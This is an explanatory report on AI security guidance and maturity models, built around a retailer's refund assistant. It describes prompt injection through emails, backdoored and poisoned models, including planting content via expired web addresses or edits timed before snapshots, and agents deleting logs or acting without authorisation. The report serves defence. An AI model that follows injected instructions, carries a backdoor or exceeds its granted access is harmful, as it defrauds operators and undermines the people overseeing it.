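# Securing AI Systems: Recommended Practices and How Organisations Measure Their Maturity

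## What has to be defended, and who writes the guidance

AI security, a young branch of computer security, protects AI systems against people who try to steal them, tamper with them or abuse the access those systems have. Government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups now publish detailed advice on it, and since 2025 several have added maturity models, which are scales for grading how established and consistent an organisation's practices are. The main open question about these scales is how closely a high grade corresponds to a system's ability to withstand attack.

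### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a model plus the data, software and tools around it, and the access people have to them. Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The assistant uses a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. For each task, the model receives a prompt that begins with the retailer's standing instructions, such as "refund only unopened goods". Other software fetches relevant documents, such as the returns policy, and adds them to the prompt. The model can also call tools that query the order database or send money. These tools need credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove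 a request comes from an authorised account.

An assistant like this is an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools with little step-by-step human direction. In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain list mostly the same parts, plus a memory and a planning workflow. They warn that every added part gives an attacker another way in.

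Attackers target different parts of an AI system for different reasons. The danger with the weights is theft. A retailer that rents a supplier's model over the internet never holds the weights, so the supplier has to protect them. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers must protect confidential weights in proportion to their value. Developers who let outsiders query a model must also guard against attackers using the answers to reverse-engineer it, for example by limiting the rate of queries.

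Attackers can poison training data by planting corrupted examples that teach the model a wrong or hidden behaviour. The UK government expects that developers will discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it wants them to record the source of public training data, including the URL of each copied web page and the date they obtained it. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can at least check whether the model trained on it.

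Retrieved documents and prompts are easier targets, since an attacker can put text in front of the model by sending an email or editing a web page, without access to its training. Such text does damage through the tools and credentials the model can use. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or store them badly. The thief then acts under the agent's name, and the logs look normal. Attackers also publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. An agent system as a whole is also an attractive target because it gathers users' requests, internal documents and keys in one place.

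The terminology is still changing. On 9 November, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a new draft taxonomy of attacks. It concentrates on agents and has a separate index for attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that monitors an inbox. An attacker sends a phishing email whose text tells the agent to download a file containing malware, so no employee has to click on anything.

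The attack resembles an older one, SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

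A language model has no such gap. The retailer's instructions, the customer's email and the returns policy reach it as one run of text, and the model computes a likely continuation of that text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or part of a word.

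Developers have tried to separate instructions from data by detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions, and marking for the model which text is data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* objects that each of these methods imposes a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make one. The methods may make attacks fail more often, but they cannot provide the assurance that a parameterised query does.

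The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", security researchers' term for a program with extensive rights that somebody with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but the NCSC calls a language model "inherently confusable", and The Record quotes the agency's view that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". Designers should therefore reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's advice that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains. It would be useful for the retailer to know how much money the assistant could pay out if an email fooled it.

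This argument rests on how the models work. It gives good reason to distrust any promise of immunity, but only testing can settle how often attacks succeed against a well-defended system. The NCSC says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

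### Controls, processes and outcomes

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that somebody can check for, such as a rule in the retailer's payment software that blocks every refund above £50 until an employee approves it. A process is the regular way people choose, run and review controls. For example, the finance and security teams might meet every quarter to check the assistant's permissions and remove those it no longer needs. An outcome is the result of an attempted attack, in this case whether a forged email gets money out of the retailer.

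Any of these can be in good order while the others are not. The £50 rule may work on the day a developer installs it and fail a year later, when another developer connects a second payment tool that bypasses it. The quarterly review ought to catch the new tool, but reviewers can meet on schedule, keep minutes and sign off, and still miss it. A year without fraud may be due to good defences, or nobody may have tried. Controls and processes leave settings and records, so an assessor can inspect them far more easily than outcomes, which is probably why so much guidance focuses on them.

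NIST uses the word "outcome" in another sense, which can mislead readers. Its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that organisations of all kinds use, lists what it calls outcomes. One of them, a worked example in the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), is that the organisation manages "identities and credentials for authorized users, services, and hardware". This describes conditions inside the organisation and is closer to a process than to a result under attack, so a retailer could achieve every outcome of this sort and still lose money to a forged email.

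### Four kinds of document

Much of the confusion about AI security guidance comes from mistaking one kind of document for another. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a risk framework, a structured way to think through what could go wrong with an AI system and who should deal with it. It covers risks well beyond attacks, such as unfair or unreliable results. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is a control catalogue, a list of safeguards that an organisation can compare with its own. NIST's SP 800-53 is a much older catalogue that covers information systems of every kind. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adapted to one type of system.

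ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management-system standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its work with AI, such as a policy, named responsibilities, internal audits and regular management reviews. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. A maturity model provides a scale for grading the practices an organisation has or lacks.

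| Kind of document | Question it helps to settle | What the retailer might get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | What could go wrong, and whose job is it? | A finding that forged emails could trigger refunds, and a named owner for that risk |
| Control catalogue | Which safeguards should we have? | The rule that an employee approves large refunds |
| Management-system standard | How do we keep the work going and correct it? | A schedule of audits and reviews, with people responsible for them |
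| Maturity model | How established are our practices? | A grade showing that staff follow the approval rule but nobody measures how well it works |

A risk framework does not contain the settings for a retailer's payment tool, and a customer cannot learn from a management system certificate which attacks the assistant can resist. Organisations also have more freedom in how they use these documents than the official tone suggests. NIST invites them to take "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them from its overlays and from the playbook that accompanies its risk framework. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say that they use this guidance and still share hardly any controls.

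### AI security as part of cyber security

The agencies agree that AI security belongs within existing cyber security work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to handle it inside their existing cyber security frameworks. They reason that AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. The UK government treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. NIST told participants in an April 2026 working session that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any type of software. Even NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which concerns agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take, builds on NIST's existing framework and incident guide.

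The case for this is strongest where the attacker's route is ordinary. A retailer that keeps its payment keys in a shared folder gains little from better-worded instructions to its model. The case is weaker for prompt injection, because ordinary security has no defence against it equivalent to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and that the tools and standards for securing agents are immature. Their position is best read as advice about who should do the work and what they should build on, not as a claim that existing controls are enough.

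NIST has two unfinished projects that put the position into practice. One of them, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the protection of AI systems themselves. In that area, NIST's sample entry for the outcome about identities and credentials is that AI systems may need their own identities, so that an organisation can trace which system did what. Under thwarting attacks, the sample entry for the same outcome is that standard cyber security practices apply.

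Readers of the draft found its priority levels unclear. In the April session, NIST suggested several remedies, including a rating of how much the AI-specific considerations for each outcome differ from the traditional ones. A security team could use such a rating to see where its current practices are enough and where it needs new ones.

The control overlays are more concrete. For each use of AI, NIST describes a typical case, assesses the risks, picks and adapts controls from SP 800-53, and then looks for risks that existing controls don't cover. The method depends on an existing security programme with ordinary controls in place, so it offers little to an organisation starting from nothing. NIST plans an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI (systems that output a score or a category, such as a fraud detector), generative AI, the development of AI systems, and agents. In April it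 expected to publish them during 2026 and early 2027.

NIST renamed both projects in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays became the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October, and the profile became the *Cyber SI Profile*. Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording.

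Progress on both has been slow. In October 2026 the overlays project offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 annotated outline of the volume on predictive AI. Organisations therefore had no NIST-selected controls to follow for agents. NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft of the profile during 2026, and NTIA, another US agency, announced that the revision would include more about agents. In mid-November NIST still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft.

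### The UK code and the ETSI standard

Europe has a finished text, which began with guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023. The UK government developed these into its code of practice of 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles, arranged by phase of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They include staff training, an inventory of assets, testing, monitoring and the safe disposal of models and data. Each principle names the groups mainly responsible for it. A company that builds or adapts a model is a "developer", and one that deploys a model in its own infrastructure, like the retailer, is a "system operator".

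In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only those who adopt it. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed the plan and that support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure support among people who chose to reply and are not evidence that the principles stop attacks.

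The government then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI first issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with a guide that works through cases such as a hospital's chatbot and a law firm's use of a freely available model. After a consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, the specification became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and five phases. On the web page that carries the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promises to update the British text to mirror ETSI's, but in May 2026 the page showed no update since the original publication.

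The new status gives the text more weight without making it law. In *A world first* (2026), ETSI presents the standard as supporting the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act and mentions that it has mapped the requirements to the Act and to NIST's profile. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists the standard as in force in Estonia from 31 December 2025, but its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation attached to it. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would consider stronger protections against AI threats through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the details still to be worked out.

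ETSI's description of the standard is somewhat too optimistic. In ETSI's January announcement, the chair of the responsible committee promised organisations "full confidence" in AI systems whose security is part of the design. The UK government was more careful in the code from which the standard was developed. Under the principle on managing threats, it warns developers and operators that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after they have applied controls.

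## Listing AI systems and checking where models and data come from

Security work on AI usually begins with an inventory of every model, agent and AI feature that an organisation uses. Without one, a security assessment covers only the systems the organisation already knows about. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says in its guidance on AI supply chains, which seven partner agencies co-signed, that managing risk requires "full visibility" of an organisation's AI systems and their suppliers.

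### What an inventory entry contains

Each system on the list needs an owner, a data classification and an approved purpose. The owner is a named person who is responsible for the system and has the authority to switch it off. The data classification records how sensitive the system's data is, on a scale such as public, internal, confidential and personal. The approved purpose is the baseline for judging later changes. If the marketing team wants a support assistant to write sales offers from customers' order histories, that new purpose needs approval.

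An entry for the retailer's assistant, which answers customers' emails and pays refunds, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Approved purpose | Answer questions about orders; refund unopened goods, with an employee approving anything above £50 |
| Data | Customers' emails, addresses and orders (personal); returns policy (public); staff guide to spotting refund fraud (confidential) |
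| Models | A language model rented from a supplier; a small search model that the retailer downloaded and runs itself |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment |
| Who can put text in front of it | Anyone who sends an email; staff who edit the policy documents |
| Next review | In three months, or on any change to a model, tool or data source |

A system's inventory entry goes out of date as soon as a developer connects another tool or the supplier replaces the model. Updating entries when such changes happen works better than an annual census. Retiring a system should also trigger an update, and somebody has to remove the system's access as well as its entry. Only 21% of respondents to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The association warns that agents often remain after their intended use and keep their permissions.

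### Finding the systems nobody listed

Shadow AI means AI tools used inside an organisation without its knowledge or approval. Security teams look for it in four main kinds of record, and each has gaps.

Network records show which internet addresses the organisation's devices contact, and a team can compare these with a list of addresses that belong to AI services. This check will miss an employee who uses a chatbot on a personal phone, and a model that runs entirely on a laptop. It will also miss an AI feature inside software the organisation already uses, because the traffic goes to the same address as before.

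Login records show who signed in to which service through the organisation's accounts, and which outside applications employees have allowed to read their email or files. They don't cover services that people join with a private email address. If an agent works through an employee's account, its activity appears in the records as the employee's.

Code scanning searches the organisation's programs for AI libraries, model files and keys for AI services. It finds what developers built, provided they stored the code in a place that is scanned. It cannot find bought products or workflows that staff in departments such as finance assembled without writing code. It also finds abandoned experiments, so someone has to check what is still running.

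Purchasing records (contracts, invoices and expense claims) reveal paid AI services, including some that are never used on the office network. They do not cover free tools or AI features that existing suppliers switch on at no extra charge.

Finding most of the shadow agents reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey would take more than one method. Respondents said such agents emerge in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), language-model platforms (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows created by developers (40%). Code scanning suits scripts and developers' workflows, while asking the supplier or reading the product's settings is more likely to reveal built-in automation. Asking staff what they use, and promising that nobody will get into trouble for answering, also helps.

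The association surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and 82% of them had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, 41% more than once. The headline of its press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which is a different claim. Some teams may since have registered the agents they found, and teams that found none may not have looked. The association also sees a contradiction between the 82% and the 68% who were confident in their view of their agents, but people who have just searched have some reason for confidence. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The result is fair evidence that unlisted agents are common, but it gives little indication of how many remain unfound.

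Another survey from the same month, with 228 responses, suggests why login records are not enough. The Cloud Security Alliance states the main finding in its title, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, sponsored the survey, and its chief executive describes agents as "inheriting human permissions, operating under shared accounts". Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports from the same survey that 67% of organisations used agents to automate tasks, while responsibility for the agents' access was fragmented. Naming one owner per system is a simple remedy for this fragmentation, even if the sponsor's interest influenced the findings.

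### From the list to the threats

Threat modelling means working out how somebody could attack a system and deciding what to do about each possible attack. The team starts from the system's inventory entry and draws how data moves between its parts. It then marks each place where an outsider can supply text or files, and considers what an attacker could achieve from there. Published lists of known risks help the team avoid overlooking something.

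The most widely used are OWASP's Top 10 lists. The list for applications built on language models appeared in a third edition in early August 2026, which hundreds of experts helped to write, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells security testing, sets out the entries and their previous places. Here they are with an example of each for the retailer's assistant:

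| 2026 rank (2025 rank) | Risk | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | An email contains hidden instructions to pay a refund |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply includes another customer's address |
| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | The refund tool can pay any amount to any account |
| 4 (3) | Supply chain | The downloaded search model contains malware |
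| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | Someone trained the search model to favour certain documents |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | Long, repetitive emails run up a huge bill for the rented model |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns rule and pays out on it |
| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the assistant's instructions and tool descriptions |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Document search returns text the customer has no right to see |
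| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | A reply contains an image link that sends order details to an attacker when a screen loads it |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not overturn it.

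Suppose each risk had one score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incident record. A risk with 100 from the vote and 10 from incidents would score 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5 overall, while one with 20 from the vote and 100 from incidents would score only 40. Something similar happened to prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident record but near the bottom of the vote, and it finished seventh.

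OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count cannot confirm it, because victims may not notice an injection or may not disclose it. Vulnerability databases also mostly collect flaws in published software, so an attack on a company's own assistant may never get an entry. OWASP's explanation also fits poorly with a remark by Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, whom ReversingLabs paraphrases as saying that attackers' techniques are advancing faster than models learn to detect them. There are good technical reasons to worry about prompt injection, but its first place on the list mainly reflects practitioners' fears.

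Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. The case for ranking this risk high is firmer, because both the vote and the incidents support it. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that restricting AI systems also limits their ability to find and repair their own security gaps. His argument is about what future systems could do, and it gives the retailer no reason to leave its refund tool without a limit.

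A general ranking can't determine the retailer's priorities. For example, excessive agency would be a much smaller risk for an assistant without a refund tool, wherever OWASP ranks it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. According to Invicti, the list for language-model applications covers the model as a component of a program, while the list for agents covers it as an actor with tools and memory. The retailer's team needs both lists because its assistant fits both descriptions.

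MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as reconnaissance or stealing credentials. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it. Each technique has a maturity label that shows whether it is only feasible, has been demonstrated, or has been used by attackers in real incidents. These labels are unrelated to the maturity of an organisation's practices.

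The team might use the catalogue to trace a refund fraud against the assistant. The attacker reads on a technical blog that the retailer uses AI to answer emails (reconnaissance), opens a customer account and places a small order (resource development), tries out wordings on a similar public model (AI attack staging), and then sends an email that triggers a payment (impact). The retailer sees little of the first three steps. It can intervene most reliably at the payment, because every version of the fraud has to go through it. MITRE (2026) did the same on a larger scale for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, mapping attack patterns to ATLAS and looking for the "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely.

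The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly, so a threat list based on it needs a date. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a project that helped to expand the catalogue with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the catalogue as a shared vocabulary, because teams without one tend to overlook risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". Teams can also treat ATLAS itself as a checklist. A more useful result is a short list of plausible attacks, each with a control and a person responsible for it.

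### AI bills of materials

Two risks in the retailer's table, supply chain and poisoning, begin outside the organisation, with whoever made the model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, libraries and services that make up an AI system. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation with these lists can search them to see which of its systems are affected.

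The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cyber security agencies, agreed in May on the minimum that a list should contain. It groups the information into seven clusters:

- the list itself, including its author, date and digital signature
- the system as a whole, including its components and how data flows between them
- the models, including version, producer, licence, known limitations and any earlier model from which the producer developed them
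- the datasets, including where the data came from, how somebody collected and labelled it, and how sensitive it is
- the infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware on which the system runs
- security properties, such as controls, certificates and links to known vulnerabilities
- performance indicators, such as robustness tests and uptime

These are in addition to the contents of an ordinary software bill of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives the current minimum for those contents.

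The G7 group does not require anyone to produce such a list, and a supplier can complete one without revealing much. If whoever compiles the list has no access to the model file, the entry for its hash, a kind of fingerprint, should read "unknown". For training methods, a link to documentation is enough. The supplier describes the security controls, and filling in the field doesn't involve testing them. The working group considered adding a field for how much a system decides on its own, which would help a customer judge how much damage a compromise could do. It left the field out for now because countries may handle this differently. The group also acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

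### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If anyone changes a single number in a model's weights, the hash will be completely different, and it is infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. A customer can therefore check a downloaded model by calculating its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published.

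The comparison fails as a safeguard if the attacker controls the download page and replaces both the file and the published hash. A digital signature deals with this. The developer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, and the check then works as follows:

1. The developer calculates the hash of the finished model file.
2. The developer uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash.
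3. The customer downloads the file and the signature, and calculates the hash of the file that arrived.
4. The customer uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

The check succeeds only if the file is the one signed with the private key. The customer must get the public key from a source the attacker doesn't control, and the developer must keep the private key safe.

These checks cover only what happened to the file after the developer finished it. If someone had already poisoned the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and every customer's check would succeed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise notes that hashes and signatures verify a dataset's integrity only against the source and don't cover changes made before publication. Methods for recording every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

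A model file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open, because some formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite 2025 research that found malicious model files repeatedly getting past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. They recommend formats that hold only weights and cannot execute code, and say these rarely have significant downsides. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus programs may not look, but another program then has to reassemble and run them.

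### Poisoned data

Poisoning can make a model worse in general or on a particular topic, or it can install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. For example, a backdoored search model in the retailer's assistant might work normally until a customer's email contains a certain odd phrase, and then put a document chosen by the attacker at the top of the results.

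Much training data comes from the web, and CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* describes two ways an attacker can plant content in it. A dataset may be a list of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired address and put new content there, which everyone who later downloads the dataset will collect. An attacker can also edit a page on a site such as an online encyclopaedia shortly before one of the site's regular snapshots, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it.

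If the people who compile a dataset record a hash of each page, anyone who downloads the pages later can detect whether an attacker has bought one of the web addresses and changed its content. Hashing doesn't help when an attacker edits a page just before the dataset's snapshot is taken, because the hash is then computed from content that is already poisoned.

Poisoning is hard to detect after training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests testing performance regularly and training several models on different data so that a compromised one stands out. Tests can reveal a general decline, but they usually miss a backdoor unless the test data contains the trigger. Developers can also remove some of the weights or train the model further, which may disrupt a malicious change but often reduces performance. The agencies consider prevention more effective than detection for data risks,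 and they recommend that organisations keep outside data on isolated systems until they have scanned it.

How often poisoning happens is unclear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites joint reporting that attackers already poison training data, and research that found several affected organisations, but it gives no rates. For most organisations that rent a model, the most immediate weakness is probably the collection of documents their own system searches.

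### Government advice on data, and access to retrieved documents

The main official advice on this subject is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued in May 2025. It covers data from a system's planning to its operation. In its announcement, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, which makes a model less accurate without any attacker. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* summarises ten steps, including checking sources, encrypting data, classifying it, controlling access to it and signing each trusted revision. Most of these are ordinary data security measures. Signed revisions are particularly useful for an assistant that looks up documents,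 because the software can refuse a document, such as a returns policy, that nobody with authority has signed.

Access control needs more thought when a model retrieves documents. A typical system cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores these in a database, converts the user's question the same way, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The permissions on the original files don't automatically follow the passages into that database. If the retailer loads its confidential fraud guide alongside the public returns policy, a customer who asks how staff spot false claims may get a passage from the guide.

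Telling the model to keep the guide secret is a weak defence. OWASP, quoted by Invicti, advises assuming that "hidden context is discoverable", so anything that reaches the prompt may reach the customer. The software should instead label each passage with who may read it, and restrict the search to permitted passages before it runs. It must take the customer's identity from the login or the verified order, never from a claim in the email. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that where several customers share a database, attackers may be able to infer what other customers' documents contain despite authentication. Storing the most sensitive material in separate databases costs more but prevents attacks through a shared one.

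Controlling who can write to the document store matters as much as controlling who can read it. An instruction that an attacker gets into the store can affect every later customer whose question retrieves it. The retailer should therefore keep incoming emails out of the store and let only a few named employees change the policy documents.

### Checking the assistant's suppliers

The retailer's inventory entry lists two external models, which need different checks. The retailer can't hash or scan the weights of the rented language model, so it has to rely on the supplier's answers and the contract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests asking suppliers questions such as how they ensure that nobody has tampered with their training data. It also suggests contract terms, including limits on using the customer's data for training, a right to audit and a clear division of responsibilities.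 The retailer should add a term requiring notice before the supplier changes the model, since its test results apply only to the version it tested.

The retailer can inspect the downloaded search model directly. It chooses a publisher that provides a bill of materials and downloads the model in a format that cannot run code. It then checks the signature, and scans and tests the file on an isolated machine. Next, it records the version and hash in a model registry, a list of the model versions it has approved, and sets up its systems to load only those versions. Each new version goes through the same steps.

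The publisher may still be unable to say where some of the training data came from. Whether that matters depends on what the model can affect. In the assistant, a poisoned search model could supply the wrong policy and cause a series of wrong refunds of up to £50 each. A retailer that also caps the daily total might reasonably accept that risk but refuse to use the same model in a system that decides who gets credit.

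## Limiting what AI agents can do

A malicious email may cause the retailer's assistant to request a refund, but the payment software controls whether any money leaves the account. Current guidance therefore prioritises limiting an agent's permissions over making its model resist attack. Ordinary software enforces those permissions the same way whatever the email contains, while a model resists each attack only with some probability, so an attacker who keeps trying may succeed.

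If a model resists 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 500, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, assuming the attempts are independent. With a model that resists 99.9%, the chance is still about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn which wordings work, but the calculation shows why a high resistance rate in tests offers little reassurance. A better model makes losses less frequent, but the retailer can also limit each refund to £50, so that it knows in advance the most it can lose on each one.

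The NCSC took this view in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because attackers can bypass them and they may be too weak for higher-risk uses. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

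An agent's risks also depend on the software around the model, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, calls a harness. The harness handles planning, tool use, checks on output and coordination between agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates the agency's update to 13 July. A separate ASD announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, describes the harness as an influence on security, governance and operational risk. Two products that use the same model can therefore carry very different risks. If the only check on a payment is in the harness, an attacker who takes over the harness can remove it, so the retailer's £50 limit belongs in the payment service.

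Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a user or agent only the access its task needs. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, promotes a broader principle of "least agency", which also limits an agent's freedom to decide and act. For example, under least privilege, an assistant that handles refunds can refund existing orders and nothing else. Under least agency, the organisation also decides whether the assistant should pay refunds by itself or only prepare them for an employee. The NCSC's August advice begins by recommending that organisations assess how much autonomy a system needs before they deploy it, and reassess this regularly.

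### Five groups of risk

The main official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance on agents by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partners. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) first published it on 1 May. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups, with a scenario for each:

| Group | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or somebody else uses its identity | An attacker takes over a procurement agent's access and approves payments |
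| Design and configuration | Developers set up access carelessly or check it only once | A support agent keeps relying on old authorisations after an attacker compromises its scheduling component |
| Behaviour | The agent does something harmful or unexpected with access it legitimately has | A malicious insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
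| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources, and one then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs are in fragments |

Only the behaviour group is mainly about the model. The others arise largely from access, settings, connections and records, which an organisation can control even if it rents the model. The firewall example shows that the groups are closely related. A better model might have refused the insider's request, but the agent could delete the logs only because it had write access to the whole file system.

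### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all before automating it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of this guidance, words some passages differently but keeps the restriction. It was issued in July and modified on 10 September.

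Organisations already use agents for more than this advice allows. The guidance itself begins by stating that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical work. In the January 2026 survey that Help Net Security reported, 67% of organisations used agents to automate tasks, although that figure doesn't show how risky the tasks were. Taken literally, the advice would also rule out the retailer's assistant, which reads customers' addresses and pays out money.

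There is a good case for the restriction. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, current tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation that cannot measure how often an agent will fail can still choose work in which failure would do little harm, and it may not give up much by doing so. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the British agency's earlier guidance that the benefits are likely to be significant, particularly where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low risk.

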